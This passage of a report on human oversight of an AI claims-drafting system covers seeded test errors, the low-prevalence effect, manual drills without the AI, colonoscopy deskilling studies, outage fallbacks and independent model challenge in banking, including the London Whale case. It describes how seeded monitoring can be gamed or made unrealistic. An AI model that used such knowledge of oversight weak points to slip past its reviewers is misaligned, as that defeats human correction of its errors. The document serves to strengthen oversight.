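After a month, about two thirds of the variation between reviewers' scores is luck. Buser and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.7 as the minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, for any decision that affects an individual. A manager who sends the lowest scorer for retraining every month would mostly be sending people who had been given difficult seeds. Waiting 77 weeks is hardly better, because a reviewer's performance can change in that time. The office could reach 0.8 in a quarter by planting about 260 seeds a week, which would take about 17 hours to review.

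These figures assume that claims reviewers differ from one another about as much as airport screeners do, and that the difficulty of the seeds stays constant. In the programming study, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An office that planted harder errors in the spring than in the autumn could mistake the resulting difference in catch rates for drift. It can reduce this risk by preparing a large stock of seeds at once and drawing from it at random. If each reviewer saw every seed once, 260 different seeds would last a year, though reviewers who discussed them with colleagues would soon recognize them.

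### Does seeding improve detection or only measure it?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to distinguish targets from everything else (their sensitivity) hardly changed. Small studies reported larger effects, so the true figure may be lower.

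Most of these experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, which is close to the claims office's error rate of 2% of drafts. But they involved searching pictures, which is a different task from checking a written decision against a file. If the effect carries over, seeds might help reviewers by making errors seem more common.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in four experiments with students who searched for a letter among similar shapes. The researchers mixed the real images with probes, which were extra images that always contained a target. In each experiment, participants found more of the targets in the real images when probes were included, and false alarms did not increase. In the third experiment, the share they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

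When participants searched for two different letters and every probe contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because probes drew people's gaze towards shapes that resembled the probed letter, but did not make them inspect more of the image.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a similar limit in a very different task. Its 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who experienced the failures later relied less blindly on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and followed wrong diagnoses just as often. This suggests that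 planting drafts that overlook a sign of fraud may not prepare the claims office's reviewers for drafts that misread a policy.

Other experiments found that people caught more targets only by raising more false alarms. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues inserted bursts of images, half of which contained a target, into a long search in which only 2% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that this was the only one of the team's seven manipulations that improved detection of rare targets, and that it also increased false alarms. Two later studies, with baggage screeners and with specialists who examine cervical cells, found a gain in sensitivity. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

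Chen and Howe kept the prevalence high instead. They compared two readers per image with a single reader who also saw many extra images containing a fake tumour, which kept the workload the same and raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, participants found more of the simulated tumours, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants did not get better at telling images with a tumour from images without one. The researchers advised against a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students. Because the comparison was with two readers, the result does not rule out a benefit over one reader without fake tumours.

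False alarms could easily cancel the benefit of seeding. If seeding raised the catch rate by 8 points, the claims office would correct 16 more errors a week, but if reviewers also wrongly overturned an extra 0.16% of the correct drafts, that gain would be lost.

These experiments also used far more probes than a measurement requires. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, probes raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. The claims office would need about 3,070 seeds a week to have errors in 25% of its drafts, and reviewing them would take 204 hours. The 100 seeds that are enough to track the group's catch rate raise the share only from 2% to 3%, so any improvement in detection is likely to be small.

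Evidence from workplaces is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Much of the performance data is secret, so outsiders cannot examine how the frequency or type of image affects the results. Current evidence supports seeding more strongly as a way to measure review than as a way to improve it.

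Feedback can make reviewers better or worse at catching rare errors. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger in experiments that gave people feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, feedback followed only the probes, so every message reminded participants that targets existed. Probes helped even without feedback, but detection of the rarely probed letter improved only with it. An organization can apply these findings by promptly telling reviewers which seeds they missed, without congratulating them on each sound draft they approve.

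In the programming study, the effect of a reminder also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the pattern is real, it favours spreading seeded errors through the week over planting them all at once.

### Restoring the catch rate

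When the catch rate has fallen, the office needs to change something about the work, because telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects both experts and beginners and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues list six groups of measures that support human oversight.

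| Group | Purpose | Example for the claims office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Makes reviewers think before they approve | Reviewers record a decision on large claims before seeing the draft |
| Decision design | Saves attention for cases that need judgement | Software checks dates and sums, and reviewers check the reasoning |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tests whether review is working | Seeded errors, review times and audits of past decisions |
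| Training and exercises | Maintains knowledge and scepticism | Reviewers practise on the kinds of error they have missed |
| Workload and scheduling | Limits fatigue | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Gives reviewers the competence and incentive to look closely | Nobody earns a bonus for the number of drafts approved |

Mitchell and colleagues base their inventory on research into automation, attention and interface design, but their position paper does not test the measures together. They suggest that a missed seeded error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. The pattern of misses can help an organization choose a response. If reviewers miss seeded errors mainly late in the day, shorter sessions are worth trying. If they miss them mainly in claims under €500, the likely cause is the rule that lets them skip the file, and the remedy is to withdraw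 that rule.

### When seeds mislead or do harm

A catch rate based on unrealistic seeded errors overstates how well reviewers catch real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose objects in a tray and 8% for items projected into baggage. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws may score well without getting any better at finding weapons.

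An office can avoid some of this by using its AI system's real mistakes, such as those found on appeal or in the blind sample. If it writes its own test errors, it should have someone vet them. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can detect flaws in experiment designs, showed human reviewers the original and altered designs side by side. The reviewers chose the sounder one, then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential.

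The planted errors should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewing systems on them. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. People may or may not have the same weakness, but an organization that plants only wrong dates and sums can't find out from its test.

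Ghanem describes checking planted errors against real ones by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. If reviewers miss 45% of the real errors in the blind sample and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5. Ghanem uses a ratio above 1 as a sign that a reviewer shares the AI's blind spots, but it could also mean that the planted errors are too easy to catch. In either case, the office should not assume that its reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones.

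People can also game the test. Reviewers may look for signs that give seeds away, or overturn doubtful drafts in the hope that one is a seed. Managers can raise the score by choosing easier seeds, and a test that everyone passes can become a formality, just as review can. It therefore helps if someone with no stake in the result selects the seeds.

Reviewers may reasonably object that they are under surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures monitor workers and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Some airports already reward or penalize screeners for their projection scores. Individual results can be useful because people differ widely. In an experiment described by Peltier and Becker, 8 of 40 people found every rare target and 3 found none. But a score based on a few weeks of seeds is mostly luck, so an office loses little by telling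 reviewers about the programme in advance, reporting only group results to managers and giving each reviewer their own results.

The most serious danger is that a seed becomes a real decision. The gun projected at an airport exists only on the screen, but in the claims office, reviewers who catch 70% of 100 seeds approve the other 30, and each of those could refuse a valid claim or pay a false one. The release system therefore has to block every seed, whatever the reviewer decides. If the block failed for 1% of the approved seeds, about 16 wrong decisions planted by the office would reach customers each year.

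The office can more safely attach seeds to copies of settled claims, giving the copies reference numbers that the payment and letter systems reject. If it alters a live draft instead, someone must still review the original afterwards. The office must also remove seeds from its statistics. Otherwise the 70 that reviewers catch each week would raise the apparent override rate from 1.4% to about 2.1%.

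## Does regular work without the AI preserve the skill to take over?

Reviewers who catch errors in an AI system's drafts may still be unable to do the work themselves when the system is down. A manual-operation exercise, such as one afternoon a month without the AI, can keep people able to decide cases unaided, make them more attentive once the AI is back on, and show that the organization can run without it. Each of these aims needs its own test, because an exercise can achieve one without the others. For example, a reviewer who decides ten claims by hand every month may stay in practice, but the office may not have noticed that the claim files are on the same server as the AI and would be unavailable if that server failed.

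### What pilots lose first

The most detailed evidence on skill comes from aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator study in which 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew with parts of the automation taken away. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Without these aids, they went off course in only one of 48 attempts during the arrival phase. They strayed from the assigned speed and altitude somewhat more often than when the autopilot was flying, but the difference was not statistically significant.

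Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to find their way by radio beacon, without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and follows the planned route. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no navigational errors. None of the 16 had been practising this kind of navigation.

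The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but about a third did not check a faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the working instruments. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they practised such failures in airline training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

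A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, found the same pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become worse at remembering procedures and recognizing abnormal situations. A likely reason is that well-practised movements become automatic and the instruments immediately show whether a movement was right, whereas pilots have to remember a step in a procedure before they can do it. In the 2014 study, pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it. Their serious errors came from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were, or decide what to do next.

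Office work consists almost entirely of such decisions. A claims reviewer who has approved drafts for a year can still use the software but may no longer think to ask for a missing repair invoice. This is an inference from pilots to office workers, and the pilot study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost.

Hand-flying skill can also fade. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This is compatible with the results of Casner and colleagues, who counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, such as more than 10 knots. Haslbeck and Hoermann scored how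 far pilots deviated from the ideal path, so they could detect a loss of precision even when pilots stayed within those limits. Pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul work, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, the result is a reason to include even 20-year veterans in manual exercises.

A practice requirement can fail to protect the skill it is meant for, as aviation rules show. US rules, as Casner and colleagues described them in 2014, let pilots go almost two years without flying before they lost the right to fly alone in visual conditions, but only six months for flight by instruments. The 16 pilots in their study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so a limit on inactivity would not have revealed that their navigation was out of practice. Many airlines permitted pilots to switch off the automation occasionally, but this did not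 ensure that they practised. A claims office with a practice requirement should count claims decided without the AI, because hours at work would include time spent approving drafts.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

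*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

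These doctors had far more manual practice than a monthly exercise would provide. After the centres introduced the AI, they switched it on only on some days, so the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If their performance really declined, lack of practice probably wasn't the cause. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, more manual work might not prevent the decline.

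The fall may also have other causes. The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which hardly changed the result. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect detection. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the pace of work had changed. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

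*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors did significantly worse in the last period than in the first.

A Japanese hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations there, performed by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed continued to improve without it, and the others stayed about the same.

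| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 53, no novices |
| When they worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | Before AI, and again after its removal | In some rooms, while AI was in use in others |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, judged by eye | At least one adenoma |
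| Result without AI | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after | No decline over three years |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline, if real, may disappear some time after the AI is removed. Even a temporary decline would matter in an outage, which happens while people are regularly using the AI, as the Polish doctors were. The Norwegian study also used a different measure, which excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could not have detected a loss confined to small ones. The AI did not measurably help Norway's experienced doctors either, and people who gain little from a tool may not come to depend on it.

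The Norwegian finding of "no significant loss" is also less conclusive than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the odds of a detection after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland. For the less experienced doctors, the first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with the three-year Japanese study.

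Together, these studies leave it uncertain whether AI erodes the skill of experienced doctors. Sánchez likewise concluded in October 2026 that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. None of the colonoscopy studies compared doctors who did regular manual exercises with doctors who did none, so they can't show how much practice would be enough to preserve the skill.

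In its position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), a European society of endoscopists recommends monitoring detection rates before, during and after the introduction of AI. It adds that a period without AI might be needed to see how AI affects doctors' abilities. An organization that doesn't test its staff before introducing AI loses the chance to get a baseline. The claims office could have had each reviewer decide the same 50 old claims before the AI arrived and a comparable set a year later.

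### Software and other office work

Most experiments outside medicine have studied people learning something. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers work with an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later skill test, according to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), and those who delegated everything to the AI learned least.

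Using AI can weaken a familiar skill too, at least briefly. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the second, participants solved 11 fraction problems, some with GPT-5's help and some without, and then three more with no help. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. People who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference.

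A 15-minute session can't erase years of schooling. The people without AI had just practised 11 problems unaided, while the people with AI had become used to quick answers. AI users also skipped more of the final problems in the first experiment, though the difference was not significant in the second. These results are better evidence about someone's first half-hour without the AI than about lasting loss of skill. They suggest that a reviewer may need a few practice cases before taking over in an outage.

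Good results with the AI can also hide how poorly people work without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. This may be because weaker solvers asked more often. But participants' scores with the AI overstated how well they would do without it, so a manager cannot judge unaided skill from assisted output.

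*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews several of these experiments, warns that they do not establish lasting skill loss. The experiments do suggest that an organization should treat new staff differently from veterans. Casner and colleagues based their advice on pilots who had first mastered flying by hand, and said that a change in basic training could invalidate it. A reviewer who joined after the AI arrived has no such mastery to maintain, the problem Bainbridge foresaw for the generation after the manual operators. That reviewer probably needs several weeks of deciding claims unaided, with feedback, before occasional exercises will help much.

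### Ten minutes at the controls

Manual work may also make people better at monitoring automation. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes a flight simulation in which participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants were supposed to notice when the automation failed, but for the first 40 minutes they usually did not.

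One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes before handing it back to the automation. In a second group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly did so. A control group left the task automated throughout. After the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more automation failures than before. Doing the task themselves may have reminded people what to look for, or simply interrupted the monotony.

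In the simulator study, Casner and colleagues asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on full autopilot and 7% of the time with neither the autopilot nor the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The study had only 16 pilots, so this correlation is weak evidence that inattention causes a loss of skill, but it fits Budzyń and colleagues' explanation of the Polish result.

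The engine-monitoring experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it does not show whether the benefit lasts even until the next day. To keep reviewers attentive, an office would do better to have them decide one claim by hand at the start of each review session than to save all the manual work for one afternoon. It would be sensible to try this when reviewers have been missing seeded errors. Claims reviewers may gain less than the participants did, because they handle one file at a time, while the participants did several tasks at once.

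### Can the organization run without the AI?

Individual practice does not prepare an organization for an outage. Someone has to decide which cases to handle first, staff need access to the files, and the fallback procedure has to match the current rules. Hospitals rehearse this in downtime drills, in which staff switch to paper records as if the electronic system had failed. A claims office could do the same by turning the AI off for everyone without warning and seeing which work stops.

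The first result of a day without the AI would probably be a backlog. The office receives about 2,000 claims a day, and its reviewers could decide 400 by hand, which would leave 1,600 waiting. Reviewing the AI's drafts of these later would take 107 hours, more than five for each reviewer, in weeks that are already full. The figure of 400 is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers who are out of practice would still take only 20 minutes per claim. If they took 30, they would decide only 267.

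A drill should therefore test how staff choose the 400 claims. They might start with those from people who have lost their homes and leave cracked windscreens until the next day. Nobody has to make that choice while the AI is running, so there may be no rule for it and no one with clear authority to set one.

Such a drill should check whether the backup plan could fail at the same time as the AI, as several outages in November 2026 showed. None had a known link to AI. Microsoft 365 began to fail on November 12, and the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Microsoft traced it to server problems after a network upgrade, according to Frank's *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (2026). Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot all had problems. An organization that planned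 to coordinate by email if it lost its AI assistant could have lost both on the same day.

The next day, communications and radar problems led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, to halt flights. There were 12,462 cancellations. During the halt, departures required coordination with the FAA's command centre, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says It Has No Indication Its Services Were Linked to FAA* (2026). The agency's fallback was to let fewer aircraft fly rather than try to handle normal traffic with degraded equipment. This was disruptive but kept the work within what people could manage.

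Workday, which supplies payroll and personnel software, had an outage the same day. Frank reports that the problem began in its disaster-recovery environment, the backup system meant to restore service after a failure. The problem disrupted connections to the live databases, and the company restricted access to some of its systems. A backup is another component that can fail, so an organization has to test it.

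These outages can't show whether drills would have helped, but they do suggest three checks for the claims office: whether the fallback shares a network, login or supplier with the AI, whether the office can reduce its intake, and whether the backup works when someone switches it on. A drill that turns off only the AI isn't enough for the first check, because other systems may fail with the AI in a real outage.

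### What an exercise costs, and who pays

Suppose each claims reviewer spends a half-day a month, just over three hours, deciding claims without the AI. The reviewer would otherwise have done 48 reviews in that time, about 2% of their monthly total of roughly 2,170. If the exercise uses real claims, the reviewer decides nine or ten by hand, which reduces the loss.

For all 20 reviewers, that comes to 960 forgone reviews and about 190 claims decided by hand each month. Making up the remaining 770 would take the office 51 hours a month. That is little time to spend if the practice keeps a long outage from stopping the office, but the benefit is uncertain. A manager with a backlog will be tempted to cancel the session, just as the office stopped deciding claims from scratch in month 2.

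An exercise without the AI may also harm the people served during it. If reviewers working alone were wrong in 4% of cases, about 8 of the 190 claims decided by hand each month would be wrong. If the AI drafted the same claims and reviewers caught 70% of its errors, only about 1 would be wrong. In medicine, the harm could be more serious. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If those rates held in practice, doctors examining 100 patients without AI would miss adenomas in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with AI.

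But AI may help less in ordinary practice than in trials. At Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas about as often without the AI as with it. The Polish centres could alternate AI days with AI-free days partly because both counted as routine care. Once an AI tool clearly improves care, withholding it to train staff becomes much harder to defend, and patients could reasonably expect to be asked.

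The office can reduce the risk by having reviewers practice on the same blind decisions it uses to measure the AI's error rate. The customer then gets a second opinion, as long as the office settles any disagreement before it sends the decision. If each reviewer makes one blind decision a day, everyone already gets about seven hours of manual work a month, more than twice as much as in the half-day session. The office would then need separate exercises mainly to test the organization as a whole.

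### Practising on old cases

Simulation avoids the harm to customers. Casner and colleagues point to evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain skills such as navigation and fault diagnosis. An office can create a simple simulation from its archive of settled claims. Reviewers can decide claims whose outcome on appeal is known, without seeing the AI's draft or the original decision, and find out immediately where they went wrong.

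The office can also choose which cases to use from the archive. A reviewer might handle one fraudulent flood claim in a year of real work but could practise on five in an afternoon. The selection needs to vary, because reviewers who see the same five frauds every spring may learn to recognize only those five. The pilots who had practised instrument failures in training did no better on the failures in the experiment.

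Practicing on old cases has drawbacks. It produces no finished work, so a reviewer who spends a half-day on it completes none of the 48 reviews they would otherwise have done. The recorded outcome may also be wrong, since many customers never appeal. And reviewers can't call the garage about a car repaired two years ago, so they don't practice that part of the job.

| Exercise | What it is best for | Time per reviewer | Main weakness |
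| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One real claim a day, decided before seeing the draft | Skill, and possibly attention | About 7 hours a month | All the office's systems are still running |
| A half-day of real claims without the AI | Skill, and finding out how fast people work unaided | Just over 3 hours a month | Customers may receive more wrong decisions |
| A half-day of settled claims | Practice on rare and difficult cases | Just over 3 hours a month | No current claims get decided |
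| An unannounced half-day with the AI off for everyone | Finding what the organization depends on | Just over 6 hours a year, if held twice | Delays for customers |

### When the work has outgrown the staff

The claims office could never decide all its claims by hand, because that would take 100 reviewers. Many organizations will be in this position, since they adopted AI to take on more work than their staff could do. Reviewers can still practise on individual claims, but the office can only prove that, without the AI, it could handle a fifth of its usual volume and choose that fifth sensibly.

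Software is a harder case because, while a claim is no bigger when AI decides it, a program written largely by AI can be more than anyone on the team understands. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* calls this gap "cognitive debt". It describes interviews in which programmers said that AI tools made work easier at first, but harder once they had to fix code they hadn't written. Such a team would learn more by introducing a fault into a copy of a working part of the program and asking two engineers to find it without AI than by writing new code by hand. If the engineers can't find the fault, the team can't maintain that part of the program on its own.

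Some AI systems do work that no one ever did by hand, such as comparing every incoming claim with millions of earlier ones to detect fraud, so there is no manual skill to preserve. The organization has to decide in advance whether to return to simpler rules, delay payment of large claims, or accept more fraud for a few days when the system is unavailable. A drill can then test that decision. If every alternative is unacceptable, the organization cannot switch the system off, and should know this before an outage or an expiring permission makes the system unavailable.

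## Can an internal challenge function stay independent?

Seeded errors and manual drills can show a manager that human review has weakened, but the manager may still do nothing about it. The same manager may choose which errors to seed, schedule the drills and write the summary for the board. An independent challenge function gives these tasks to someone else.

Suppose in month 3 someone had to examine the claims office's proposal to let reviewers read only the summary for claims under €500. That person would need to know how to decide a claim and be able to see the claim files as well as the manager's figures. They would need a boss and a budget outside the claims department, because a head of claims who funds the challenge could withdraw the money. They would also need the power to delay or restrict the change. Independence alone is not enough. The office's internal auditors may well have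 been independent, but they checked only that every file had a sign-off, so they found nothing wrong.

The examination can be small. The challenger could seed 50 errors among the summary-only claims, which would take reviewers 50 minutes in total to check. If they caught 10, the true catch rate would probably be between 11% and 33%, far below the 70% they achieve with the file open. The challenger would then have the harder task of asking the manager to withdraw a rule that saves 200 hours a week.

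### Effective challenge in US banks

Banking has the most developed version of this practice. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and estimate possible losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the harm that wrong or misused models can cause. Its guiding principle was effective challenge. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a version of the same text from the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, defines effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes.

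The regulators named three conditions for effective challenge: incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the model's developers and when the bank's pay and culture support criticism. They need enough technical knowledge to analyse the model. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and the backing of senior managers, and without it, even an accurate report may be ignored.

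The FDIC text also explains why a model's users are a poor substitute for independent challengers. Users may not object if the model hardly affects their results or would be expensive to change. They focus on whatever affects their own performance figures or pay, and they are less likely to question a result that favours them. They may even conclude that a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. In the claims office, an AI system that wrongly refuses valid claims reduces the department's costs, so the manager has less reason to look for those errors than for wrong payments.

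### The guidance in force in late 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, with much the same criteria: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

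The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI, so it applies to a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not to an AI agent that handles loan applications. The agencies leave banks to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems.

The Federal Reserve text now also ties the quality of a validation to its rigor rather than to where the validators sit in the organization. It encourages questions from users but omits the old warning that users challenge selectively. Under the text, an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is finished, with extra limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. Many managers would consider a backlog after a holiday urgent, so any such exception needs an end date.

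Regulators have begun to address the gap. They planned a formal request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). On November 4 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The framework lists independent challenge among the matters an examiner may consider, and suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation (OCC, 2026). But it sets no expectations for banks (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026), and lets them adapt the degree of independence to the use.

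A bank examiner may therefore ask who challenges a generative AI system, but neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC framework requires the bank to have anyone do it. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports risk managers' warnings that US authorities are substituting banks' own auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence.

### How a faulty model passed review at JPMorgan

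In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that its Chief Investment Office traded in London. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the trader responsible the London Whale. Regulators had issued SR 11-7 nine months before the trouble began, and the bank had a Model Review Group separate from the traders.

JPMorgan's investment office had a limit on its value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose on all but the worst days. In January 2012 it exceeded the limit four days in a row, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On January 30 it switched to a new model that cut the estimate by about half. The bank's slides, *CIO Task Force Update*, describe the Model Review Group that approved the model as independent. They also show that senior management had temporarily raised the limit for the whole bank because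 it expected the new model to produce lower estimates, so the group was reviewing a model whose result its superiors were already counting on.

The reviewers noticed that the calculation ran on spreadsheets and was prone to error. They approved it anyway, and the bank never automated it. After the losses, the bank's task force found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the modeller had intended. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, dividing by the average of 5 gives a change of 40%, but dividing by the sum of 10 gives 20%. The mistake made market movements look half as large as they were and so lowered the estimated risk. In its January 2013 report, the task force found some evidence that pressure to finish had rushed the reviewers and made them more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

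Nearly all the criticism inside JPMorgan's investment office favoured lower estimates of risk. Its traders, analysts and risk staff often criticised the risk measures as inaccurate and proposed changes that lowered them, according to a passage of the Senate's investigation in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). Another measure indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion. One of the office's risk managers called that figure "garbage", according to Insider Monkey's summary of the Senate's findings, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*.

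A second internal check failed that May, though no formula was wrong. The traders had been valuing their positions near the middle of the range of market prices, but during the first quarter they moved toward whichever end made their losses look smallest. The bank's Controller, who was responsible for its accounts, reviewed and upheld these valuations. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the valuations left out $512 million in losses beyond the $719 million the investment office had reported. Senior staff had noticed the shift, and one discussed it by phone with a manager in that office, but the Controller's written assessment did not mention it. The bank's outside auditor agreed with the Controller's conclusions.

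Most of the prices were permissible individually, but they were all skewed in the same direction, which the Controller's assessment did not address. The bank restated its results by $660 million in July, after investigators had listened to recordings of the traders disparaging their own prices. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recounts that the bank's disputes with its trading partners over the valuations had ended once the chief market risk officer made the office use prices from an outside service. An organization that uses AI can apply the same remedy by having a challenger compare the AI's decisions with a blind sample, which leaves less to argue about than asking whether each relaxation of review was defensible.

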